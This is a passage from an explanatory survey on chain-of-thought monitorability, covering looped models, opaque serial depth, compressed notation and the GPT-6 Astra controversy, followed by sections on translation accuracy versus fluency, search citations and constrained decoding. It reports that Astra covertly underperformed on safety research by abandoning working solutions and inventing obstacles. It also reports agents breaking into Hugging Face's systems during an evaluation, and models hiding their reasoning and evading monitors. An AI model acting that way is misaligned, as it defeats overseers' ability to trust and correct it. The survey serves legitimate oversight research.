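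*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a competing method from the same month, does use a judge. A language model reads the reasoning without the final answer and predicts whether a specified behaviour occurred. The reasoning earns 4 points if the judge correctly detects the behaviour, loses 2 if the judge is wrong, and gets nothing if the judge correctly reports that the behaviour didn't occur. Because the reward depends on the judge's accuracy and not on how clean the reasoning looks, the method avoids the crudest form of the conflict between polish and candour. But it doesn't reward correct answers or guarantee that the model stays as accurate. It also needs someone to name the behaviour in advance, whereas Anwar and colleagues want reasoning that would expose problems nobody has thought to look for. They tested their method on models that researchers had set up for the purpose, and they leave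 open whether the gains would survive further training or appear in stronger systems.

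## Reasoning that people cannot read

Language rewards and prover-verifier games shape the reasoning a model writes down. Developers can also build models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down, or that write it in a form people can barely follow. These models may be more capable or cheaper to run because they do not have to put every intermediate result into words.

Words can carry only a little of what a language model computes. To write a token, the model runs its input through every layer and uses the thousands of numbers that result to pick one entry from a fixed vocabulary. With 100,000 entries, that choice carries less than 17 bits of information. When the model processes later tokens, it can look up some of what its layers computed for earlier ones, but a result from the last layer can only get back to the first layer as a token. If a model has partly computed two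 approaches to a proof and writes "try induction", most of the last layer's work on the other approach is lost.

Ordinary prose is also longer than a model needs. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* that complete sentences and linking words help people follow and remember a text, but make it less dense. Every extra token takes computing time. Keeping reasoning out of the text also makes a model harder to distil.

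### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth, also known as looping, gives a model more computation between one token and the next. Where an ordinary transformer runs its layers once per token, a looped transformer feeds the output of later layers back into earlier ones and runs them again before it writes anything. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, write a model that loops $T$ times as

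$$F^{(T)} = \text{output} \circ \underbrace{M \circ \cdots \circ M}_{T \text{ times}} \circ \text{embedding}$$

where the embedding turns tokens into numbers, $M$ is the whole stack of layers, and the output step turns the final numbers into a token. Some designs loop only the middle layers.

The loops share one set of weights, so the model takes up less memory than its depth suggests. Ouro-2.6B, a looped model from the Chinese company ByteDance, stores 48 layers and normally runs them four times, so information passes through 192 layers. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of a model that loops 100 layers twice, which might reason nearly as well as one with 200 separate layers. Each token would still take about as much computation as it would in the 200-layer model.

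As a simplified example, suppose each layer of a model can do one step of a 1,000-step task, and each step needs the result of the one before. The last token the model writes is the answer, and the earlier tokens are its written reasoning, which records intermediate results.

| Model | Steps per token | Fewest tokens needed | Intermediate results written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, run once | 100 | 10 | 9 |
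| 100 layers, looped twice | 200 | 5 | 4 |
| 100 layers, looped ten times | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

If a model runs its 100 layers once, a reader can check the work every 100 steps, but if it loops through them ten times, the reader sees only the answer. This is the least the model must write. It could write more, and it would need more tokens if an intermediate result didn't fit into one. The step counts are also simplified, because real layers don't each do exactly one step.

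Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, prove a formal version of this. They construct a looped transformer that can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. Looping it $L$ times divides the number of tokens it writes by $L$, and also divides by $L$ the length of text it has to look back over. (The result needs $L$ to stay small enough relative to the memory the program uses.)

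Zhou and Lu's proof shows what such a network can do with the right weights, but not that training would produce those weights, and they ran no experiments. They suspect that many loops could make learning harder, because predicting the next token gives no direct guidance on the steps in between. The tokens in their construction are machine symbols rather than words, so a person would struggle to read even the steps the network does write.

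### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of dependent steps a system can carry out without passing through something a person could read. In the simplified example, it is 100 for the ordinary model, 200 with two loops and 1,000 with ten. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the measure in 2026, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since developed a version that companies could report.

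Counting layers wouldn't be enough, because developers can disagree about what a layer is. Redwood Research instead imagines the network as a circuit in which every operation takes two numbers and returns one. Adding up eight numbers then takes three rounds, since the first round leaves four sums, the second leaves two, and the third leaves one. In general, combining $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. For a standard transformer, this gives roughly

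$$\text{depth} = \text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil\log_2 \text{width}\rceil + \lceil\log_2 \text{text length}\rceil + 17\right)$$

where width is how many numbers the model carries for each token, and the brackets mean rounding up.

A hypothetical model has 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text length of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of its width and text length are 13 and 17, so its depth is $100 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 8{,}600$. Doubling the width raises the depth only to 9,000, but looping the layers twice raises it to 17,200. Redwood Research reports that no open model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000, and that depth has hardly grown in open models in recent years. Doubling depth by looping would therefore match years of ordinary scaling.

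Other designs could go much further. In latent reasoning, which Meta tried in its COCONUT system, a model feeds its internal numbers back in as the next input instead of first turning them into a token. If the hypothetical model did this 1,000 times in a row, its depth would be 8.6 million. A looped model with two or three loops is much closer in depth to an ordinary transformer than to this model.

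Redwood Research defines "readable" broadly. A token qualifies if the model first learned its meaning from human-made text, code or images, and nobody has since changed the model to use it as another kind of data. Reinforcement learning doesn't disqualify it, even if the resulting chain of thought is gibberish. By this standard, R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese is fully readable. The advantage is that a developer can work out the depth from the design, before spending money on training, whereas monitorability can only be measured once the model exists and depends on which tests the developer chooses.

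Depth sets an upper limit on how much a model could do unseen, and the model may do much less. The depth count can also mislead. Redwood Research got a high figure for the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which performs many small operations one after another that add little computation. It attributes the high figure to a flaw in its own definition of depth.

### Text that models can read and people can't

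A model can also write tokens that are not meant for people to read. Zhu and colleagues asked language models to compress documents without worrying about human readers. Without extra training, the models mixed languages, abbreviations, arrows and emojis into a dense notation, which the team calls BabelTele. By the team's measure, it kept 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length.

BabelTele text is very unlike ordinary English. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens each time. Llama-3-8B's perplexity was 9.6 on the original documents, 11.3 on ordinary summaries and 176.6 on BabelTele. University students answered questions about the documents less accurately when they had only the compressed version, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed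 accurate. That comparison used just 10 documents with three questions each, so the direction of the difference is better supported than its size.

Other models can often read the notation, but how well they do depends on which model wrote it. On a larger set of questions, a DeepSeek model answered 94.4% correctly with the original documents, 90.2% with versions compressed by GPT-5.4, and only 69.6% with versions compressed by Kimi. Very strong compression also tended to make the reading model reason for longer before answering, which used up some of the tokens saved.

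The experiment used existing documents, so it doesn't show that models compress their own reasoning this way. It does show that text can be efficient for a language model without being readable to people, and developers who pay by the token have a reason to want efficient text. Measuring opaque serial depth wouldn't reveal a switch to such text, because BabelTele consists of ordinary tokens with roughly their ordinary meanings. An overseer may still be able to use another model to translate BabelTele into English, whereas the extra steps in a looped model leave no text to translate.

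### Loop depth and monitorability in small models

Wang and colleagues tested whether looping makes a model harder to monitor. They used the Ouro models, which have 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, because a researcher can change the number of loops without changing anything else. They ran each model with four loops (the default), six and eight.

In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included a user's correct guess at the answer. A second language model read the chain of thought and judged whether it acknowledged relying on the guess. The other three tasks supplied a condition that the model was supposed to take into account. The team also repeated every task while telling the model to conceal the influence of the added information.

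The score has to account for questions the model would have answered correctly without the guess. Suppose it answers 40% of questions correctly without the guess and 80% with it. At least half of its correct answers with the guess depend on it, so a good monitor should flag at least half of them. If it flags 30% of them, the monitorability score is $0.3/0.5 = 60\%$. Scores are capped at 100%.

Under one of the two instructions to conceal, the smaller model's scores fell on three tasks:

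| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly steady. Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were generally harder to monitor. That comparison is less reliable because the models also differed in their training data and methods.

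The simplified example doesn't explain the large drop on the logic questions. If looping worked only by letting a model write less, shorter reasoning should explain the lower scores. But Wang and colleagues found that none of reasoning length, task difficulty or the models' success rate fully accounted for the change. In some examples, the model with more loops treated the guess as a separate check on its answer, or left it out.

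This early evidence comes from one family of very small models and only 50 logic questions, and eight loops is twice the number the models normally use. The declines also appeared when researchers told the models to hide something. A developer could reasonably conclude that looping needs testing on each model, but not that a looped model is necessarily opaque.

### GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, looping became publicly controversial because of OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a technique that improved Astra's performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Other outlets identified the technique as recurrent depth. In October, Wang and colleagues wrote more cautiously that people had speculated that Astra used a looped architecture.

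OpenAI's researchers objected to the coverage. They said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in Understanding AI). He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons other than changes in architecture.

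A factor of two is small compared with what latent reasoning could do, and it rules out the most alarming interpretations of the news. But in the simplified example, a factor of two cuts the written intermediate results from nine to four. OpenAI also never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't turn the statement into a number or check it.

Some of the coverage also exaggerated what looping does. Kahn writes that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer. According to Understanding AI, Astra can often answer easier problems directly but still writes a chain of thought for harder ones, though it is shorter and may be harder to interpret. The newsletter also cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without any chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. For example, if Fable succeeded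 on 20% of such tasks, Astra would succeed on about 68%.

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released Astra, reports that the model is better able than Sol to control its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text.

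The same overview describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it behaves more as its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor.

The two findings aren't fully independent, though. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor flags 80 of them. If the monitor flags 40 of Astra's tasks, Astra may have misbehaved in 50 tasks, with the monitor still catching 80%, or in 100 tasks, with the monitor catching only 40%. To the extent that the monitor relies on the chain of thought, a drop in flags can come from better behaviour, less revealing reasoning, or both. Tests that check what a model did, without relying on its reasoning,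 are better evidence of improvement.

OpenAI later found a problem that casts some doubt on the description "better aligned". thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes the company's report that Astra had been abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. In a controlled comparison of matched coding tasks, Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when researchers framed the work as safety research, and about 16% when they framed it as capabilities research.

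In most of the sessions where OpenAI first noticed the problem, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the company's monitors did not flag it. One OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and that Astra might treat such tasks as suspicious without openly refusing them. Researchers found the underperformance by examining the work, and would usually have missed it if they had read only the reasoning.

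### Why critics objected to a modest change

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Much of what people know about the attack comes from the agents' chains of thought, the written reasoning that investigators used to work out what went wrong. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, pointed to this when he told Kahn that using recurrent depth was "potentially reckless".

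Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the AI industry's few red lines. Several other experts were less worried about Astra than about what would follow it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI and now runs a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and asked him to lead work on a common industry standard.

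This objection is stronger than the claim that Astra is already unreadable. Looping can increase in small steps, each of which can save money and reduce monitorability only a little, and a company that refuses to go further may lose business to one that does. But the objection gives no reason to stop at any particular depth. One loop more than GPT-4 isn't obviously worse than making an ordinary model deeper by the same amount.

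Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom were lead authors on the 2025 position paper on monitorability. In an open letter, the three urged AI companies not to reduce monitorability further while relying on it for safety. They believe they lost their jobs for advocating this. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information in a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Understanding AI.

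### Causes other than looping

Pachocki's claim that monitoring would get harder anyway is partly testable. In his September 2026 essay, he links models' growing ability to do without written reasoning to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He doesn't mention recurrent depth among the reasons monitoring is getting harder.

He and his colleagues published a fuller study two months later. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indirect measures. The first is how well a model reasons without writing anything down, because a model that does this well can leave its reasoning out of its chain of thought. The second is controllability, or how well a model can change its chain of thought on request, because a highly controllable model could in principle disguise its reasoning.

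The researchers found that models that predict text better in pretraining also reason better without writing out their reasoning. Some architectural changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

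This evidence can support both sides of the Astra dispute. If better pretraining alone lets models reason without writing out their steps, then Pachocki was right that a ban on looping wouldn't preserve monitorability. But architecture is also one of the listed causes, so his critics were right to treat it as one. For Astra, Redwood Research calls the cause of the decline unclear, but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

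In March 2026, OpenAI and several universities tested whether models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, the study covered at least 13 models, and most succeeded less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote in its reasoning that it had used the word and then used it four more times. Reinforcement learning reduced models' ability to follow such instructions by a factor of more than ten. OpenAI considered the results encouraging.

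Six months later, Astra could do it most of the time. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives these success rates for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Followed instructions about its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Control is harder over longer chains, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from March. But the rise from 1.7% to 60.9% was measured over the same range of lengths and is too large to dismiss. The November finding that reinforcement learning can increase controllability means the earlier result was not a dependable safeguard.

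Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests for the November study, models with more control over their chains of thought were no more successful at evading monitoring. OpenAI therefore calls both measures imperfect proxies. However, models can sometimes evade monitors that read their reasoning, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor is better at this in some tests.

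The value of the remaining text also depends on who reads it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. A later test by the UK government's AI Security Institute had the opposite result, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In that test, GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of them. It missed 51% when it also received the full chain of thought.

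Exame notes that OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. The reasoning may have given the monitor a plausible excuse for actions that looked suspicious by themselves. The monitor and the model it was checking also came from the same family and may share blind spots. If either explanation is right, making reasoning longer and more fluent would not be enough to make it useful for oversight.

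### Asking companies to report the trade-off

Pachocki hopes to improve monitorability by learning how different training goals interact, and by combining the chain of thought with monitors that read a network's internal activations. Developers can also accept the "monitorability tax" of using a smaller model that reasons for longer. Outsiders can't judge whether a company is doing enough unless they know what it has changed and what effect that had.

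Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, asks AI companies to disclose three kinds of information:

- **Architecture.** Companies would report how much reasoning or communication between agents their designs allow outside readable text, with outsiders verifying the report. Redwood Research suggests opaque serial depth as the basic measure.
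- **Evidence.** Companies would regularly publish what they know about how monitorability varies with architecture and training. Independent experts would see the unredacted results, run experiments of their own and publish their findings.
- **Policy.** Companies would explain which designs they consider risky, what evidence would show that such a design is safe to monitor, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

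The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, provided they are at least as capable as the best public models were six months earlier. Covering prototypes matters because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built a product on it. It would also let researchers compare designs that are never released.

Companies will worry about giving away trade secrets. Under the proposal, they would report a depth figure instead of the design itself to limit this risk, perhaps as a multiple of some open model's depth. The people checking the figure wouldn't have to see the architecture. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements to them. Redwood Research admits that companies would still have to share some intellectual property and argues that the public interest justifies it.

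Under the proposal, OpenAI would calculate Astra's depth by a published method, apply the same method to open models, and have someone outside the company confirm the result. Readers would then have a more precise figure than Pachocki's "factor of two", such as 1.2 or 1.9 times the depth of a familiar model, and could compare it with the measured fall in monitorability.

A depth figure alone is not enough, because a company could keep depth constant and still lose monitorability through better pretraining, more reinforcement learning or text like BabelTele. The proposal partly addresses this by also calling for evidence about training methods, and it suggests comparing a model's ability without written reasoning to its overall ability. If a new method raises both in the usual proportion, the model is probably just more capable. If the ability to reason without writing rises much faster, the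 method is probably moving reasoning out of the text.

Redwood Research doesn't set a maximum depth or a minimum level of monitorability, so a company could comply by publishing a policy that always puts performance first. The three dismissed researchers go further and ask companies to stop reducing monitorability for as long as their safety depends on it.

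## Natural wording and fixed formats against exact content

Making a model's output sound natural can make its content less exact. Researchers have studied this longest in machine translation, where they can compare every output with a source text. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) give the example of the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The obvious translation, "My teacher is nice", is natural English but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes this but sounds odd.

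Early evaluators of machine translation scored fluency and accuracy separately. ALPAC, an American committee that reviewed the field in the 1960s, considered intelligibility and fidelity. DARPA later used fluency and adequacy. Adequacy, the equivalent of precision in translation, is how much of the source's meaning the translation keeps. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) began with both scores, but soon switched to rankings and then to one overall score. Raters seemed to find the two qualities hard to tell apart, and systems trained only for accuracy were becoming fluent anyway.

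### Why matching natural text can cost accuracy

The formal argument for a conflict comes from image restoration, where a program tries to recover a photograph from a blurred or noisy copy. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, start from the usual measure of accuracy, squared error. The best guess by that measure is an average of all the possible originals, weighted by how likely each is. An average of sharp pictures is blurry, so the most accurate guess doesn't look like a real photograph.

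Choosing the single most likely original avoids the blur but distorts the results in another way. When Blau and Michaeli tried it on noisy pictures of handwritten digits, with some blank pictures mixed in, more of the guesses came out blank as the noise increased. They proved that no measure of accuracy reliably avoids such distortions if the damaged copy leaves some doubt about the original.

The same can happen with words. Suppose a source word means A in 60% of similar contexts and B in the other 40%, and nothing else in the text indicates which is meant. A system that always writes A is right 60% of the time. A system that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is right in only 52% of cases, because its choice and the meaning are both A in 36% (0.6 × 0.6) and both B in 16% (0.4 × 0.4).

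Blau and Michaeli measure naturalness by asking how well the best possible observer could tell the system's output from the real thing. If half the samples come from each, the observer is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}d$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two distributions. Here that is just the difference between how often the system writes A and how often people mean it.

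| How often the system writes A | Right translations | Observer's success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 56% | 60% |
| 60% | 52% | 50% (a coin toss) |

The trade-off exists only because the system lacks information. If the context always made the meaning clear, the system could always be right and would also use A and B in their natural proportions. If the context made it clear in half the cases, always guessing A in the rest would give 80% accuracy and matching the proportions would give 76%, so matching would lose 4 points of accuracy instead of 8. A better model, or a longer passage to translate, can therefore reduce the trade-off.

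Blau and Michaeli also show that, for squared error, perfectly natural output never requires more than twice the smallest possible error. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how information theorists have since extended this result to compressed images, where there is a trade-off between file size, accuracy and naturalness.

Flamich and colleagues adapted the argument to translation. They define $A(N)$ as the highest accuracy any system can reach with naturalness of at least $N$, and prove that $A(N)$ never rises as $N$ rises, since a stricter requirement can't improve the best result. They also prove that the curve is concave for common measures of naturalness. This means that the more natural a system already is, the more accuracy it has to give up for each further gain in naturalness, and the same holds when trading naturalness for accuracy.

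Flamich and colleagues' more important claim is that the most accurate translation system won't produce perfectly natural text. They argue that its German would depend on the source language, whereas ordinary German doesn't, so the two would match only by coincidence. The argument seems right, but it doesn't show how large the trade-off is. They expect it to be small between close languages such as Spanish and Catalan, and larger between German and Japanese.

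### What "natural" means in this result

In this theory, naturalness is a property of a system's output as a whole. A system is perfectly natural if nobody could reliably tell its translations from a collection of text originally written in the target language. The system that always writes A fails this test because B never appears, even if each translation reads well on its own.

Natural text in this sense doesn't have to be true, clear or relevant. A translation program that ignored the source and printed random sentences from German newspapers would produce perfectly natural text, but it would be useless. Naturalness also depends on which collection of texts someone chooses as the standard. Text that matches a collection of legal contracts would sound strange in a novel.

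The theorem therefore doesn't show that an accurate sentence has to be awkward, and Flamich and colleagues accept that many translations are both accurate and fluent. Experiments would have to test whether the conflict matters for fluency as readers experience it.

Flamich and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to generate 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in the WMT 2024 test set. They then repeatedly selected the best translation of each sentence, gradually giving more weight to naturalness and less to accuracy. Accuracy fell as naturalness rose, as the theory predicts. However, they measured naturalness by the probability another language model assigned to the text, which also rewards predictable phrasing.

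Human ratings of the competition systems are better evidence. The more accurate systems were also more fluent among the weaker entrants, but tended to be less fluent among the strongest, most clearly in translation from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. The translation company Unbabel built its system to do well on an automatic accuracy score, and the system led the automatic rankings. Human raters found it quite accurate but less fluent, and preferred other systems.

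### Why the trade-off disappears in averages

Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, explain why researchers had disagreed about whether the conflict exists. Across a whole collection of translations, accuracy and fluency often rise and fall together. Among different translations of the same sentence, they usually pull apart. These are three translations of "I issued you a refund of the book", with scores out of 25:

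| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 |

"Gab" only means "gave". "Stellte … aus" is the exact verb for issuing something, but it is in a tense Germans typically keep for formal writing.

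The positive correlation between accuracy and fluency across a collection probably arises because some sentences are harder to translate than others. Suppose one translation of an easy sentence scores 25 for accuracy and 24 for fluency, and another scores 24 for accuracy and 25 for fluency. For a hard sentence, one translation scores 16 for accuracy and 15 for fluency, and another scores 15 for accuracy and 16 for fluency. Within each pair, the more accurate translation is less fluent, but across all four translations the two scores rise together because both translations of the hard sentence score lower on both measures.

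Lim and colleagues use probabilities to explain the negative correlation within a sentence. If $x$ is the source and $y$ a translation, then

$$\log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first term represents accuracy, since a translation that loses information makes the source hard to recover. The second represents fluency, or how probable the translation is as German. On the right, $p(x)$ is fixed because every candidate translates the same source. If a translator chooses between candidates that are about equally good overall, $p(y \mid x)$ is roughly constant too. The two terms on the left then have a constant sum, so one can rise only if the other falls.

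The trade-off therefore depends partly on which candidate translations are compared. A careless translation can be both inaccurate and clumsy, and fixing it doesn't require trading accuracy for fluency. The two start to conflict once the obvious mistakes are gone, which fits the pattern Flamich and colleagues found among weak and strong systems.

The human ratings support only part of Lim and colleagues' account. In both rated collections, accuracy and fluency were negatively correlated for most sentences. But the positive correlation across the whole collection appeared only in the WMT data, at 0.39. In translations by learners it was slightly negative, at −0.09. With probabilities from a translation model instead of ratings, the correlations across collections were much higher, at 0.63 to 0.69. Sentence length may explain some of that, since longer sentences get lower probabilities even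 when they are idiomatic.

The result within sentences is more useful to designers, because a system always has to choose between translations of a given sentence.

### How a single score hides the choice

Training a system to raise one overall score leaves the balance between accuracy and fluency to whoever designed the score. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, compared pairs of translation systems on five WMT test sets. In 26% to 33% of pairs, one system was more accurate and the other more fluent. On average, the overall human score agreed with accuracy on the order of 96% of pairs, but with fluency on only 76%.

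Accuracy dominates partly because of which systems enter the competition. If they differ a lot in accuracy and only a little in fluency, accuracy decides the overall ranking. The organisers then favour the automatic scores that best reproduce that ranking, which are the ones that track accuracy, and developers then use those scores.

Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, propose that evaluators choose the balance openly. Their setting is

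$$\beta = \frac{\text{variance in accuracy}}{\text{variance in accuracy} + \text{variance in fluency}}$$

The average variances from the 2025 comparison, 0.36 and 0.12, would give a $\beta$ of 0.75. An evaluator who wants 0.5 can reweight the systems until the two variances are equal. Shayegh and Kazemi don't claim that 0.5 is correct, because nobody knows the true mix of translation systems in use. A court might want a higher $\beta$ than a publisher of novels.

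Hurried ratings can also hide the difference. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators reassess English–Russian translations from the 2024 competition. The translators spent a median of over six minutes on each passage, compared with 34 seconds in the original ratings, and found about seven times as many errors. The paper concludes that the best systems may already have been more accurate than the human translation but still less fluent. When accuracy and fluency were averaged, the best system scored 83.87 and the human translation 83.94, so a single score would have shown almost no difference. These results cover one language pair and one human translation of each text, and the systems are now two years old.

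### Answers with citations

A chatbot's answer has no source text to be faithful to unless it cites one. Generative search engines find web pages, write an answer from them and attach citations, so a reader can in principle check each statement. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced two measures of how well the citations support the answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

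For example, suppose an answer has four sentences. The first has two citations and the second has one, and all three citations support their sentences. The third sentence has a citation to an irrelevant page, and the fourth has no citation. Recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and precision is 3 out of 4, or 75%. This is close to what Liu and colleagues found when human raters checked four search engines in early 2023. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision 74.5%. The raters also scored fluency and usefulness from 1 to 5:

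| Search engine | Citation precision | Citation recall | Fluency | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.51 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.43 | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.59 | 4.62 |

The engine with the most accurate citations seemed the least fluent and useful, and the one with the least accurate citations seemed the most fluent and useful. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between precision and perceived usefulness. This is limited evidence, because the figure matches the correlation between the four pairs of averages in the table, and usefulness varied by only 0.28 points. They also write that responses that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. A correlation between engines can't show this about individual responses, because correlations at different levels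 can be opposite, as Lim and colleagues found.

Their explanation is more convincing than the number. Bing Chat tended to copy its sources closely. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited. The citations were accurate because the text was nearly identical to the sources, but the answer was about the wrong subject. An engine that writes more freely can fit its answer to the question, but it also has more chances to make claims its sources don't support.

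*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examines the generated answers that Google shows above ordinary search results. The researchers split the answers to popular searches from March and April 2026 into 98,020 separate claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. About 4% of all claims conflicted with the cited page, and for the other 7% the researchers found nothing relevant in the page text they could retrieve.

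Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found a much worse result for health questions in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

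The two audits don't show that Google's citations got worse over the summer, because Agnoli and colleagues used long questions written to test medical AI, while Xu and colleagues used trending searches. They also counted differently. If each claim has an 89% chance of being supported, a sentence with three independent claims is fully supported only about 70% of the time (0.89³). The estimate for health questions depends on an automatic checker that agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. When they disagreed, the checker was usually too strict, and Agnoli and colleagues corrected for this.

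The measured citation accuracy of deep research agents, which search many pages and write long reports, also varies with the test. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found accuracy between 40% and 80%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark where accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another where the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Citation accuracy is still a problem, but these figures differ too much between tests to show how quickly it is improving.

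Accurate citations don't guarantee a correct answer either. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the health overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found no relation between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. An overview can correctly repeat an inaccurate page, or say something true and cite the wrong page for it. Citations let readers check a statement, which matters most for high-risk questions, but the overviews had no citations for 17.6% of those questions, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones.

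### Forcing an answer into a format

Sometimes the reader is another program, and then precision includes the exact form of the answer. A bank's software might expect a decision in JSON, a standard format of named fields:

`{"decision": "refuse", "score": 570}`

If the model opens with a friendly sentence or leaves out a bracket, the software can't read the answer. The bank can describe the format in the prompt and hope the model follows it, or use constrained decoding, which prevents formatting errors.

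A language model gives every possible next token a probability. In constrained decoding, a separate program keeps track of the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest:

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in \text{allowed}} p(s)}$$

For example, suppose the "decision" field allows only "approve" and "refuse", each of which is one token. The model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.20, "approve" 0.05, and other tokens, such as "probably" and "unclear", the remaining 0.75. The program excludes those other tokens and rescales the two allowed probabilities to add up to 1, so "refuse" gets 0.8 and "approve" 0.2. The model then picks one, and the program repeats the process for the next token. If the model finishes its answer, the answer always matches the required format.

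The content may be wrong, and the constraint can make it worse. Suppose the bank's form allows two reasons for a refusal, "income too low" and "credit history too short". Without the constraint, the model would begin with "income" 60% of the time. In most of those cases it would write "income not verified", which the form doesn't allow, and in only 10% of them would it write "income too low". It would begin with "credit" the other 40% of the time, and in 90% of those cases it would write "credit history too short".

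| Reason | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Income too low | 6% | 60% |
| Credit history too short | 36% | 40% |
| Anything else | 58% | 0% |

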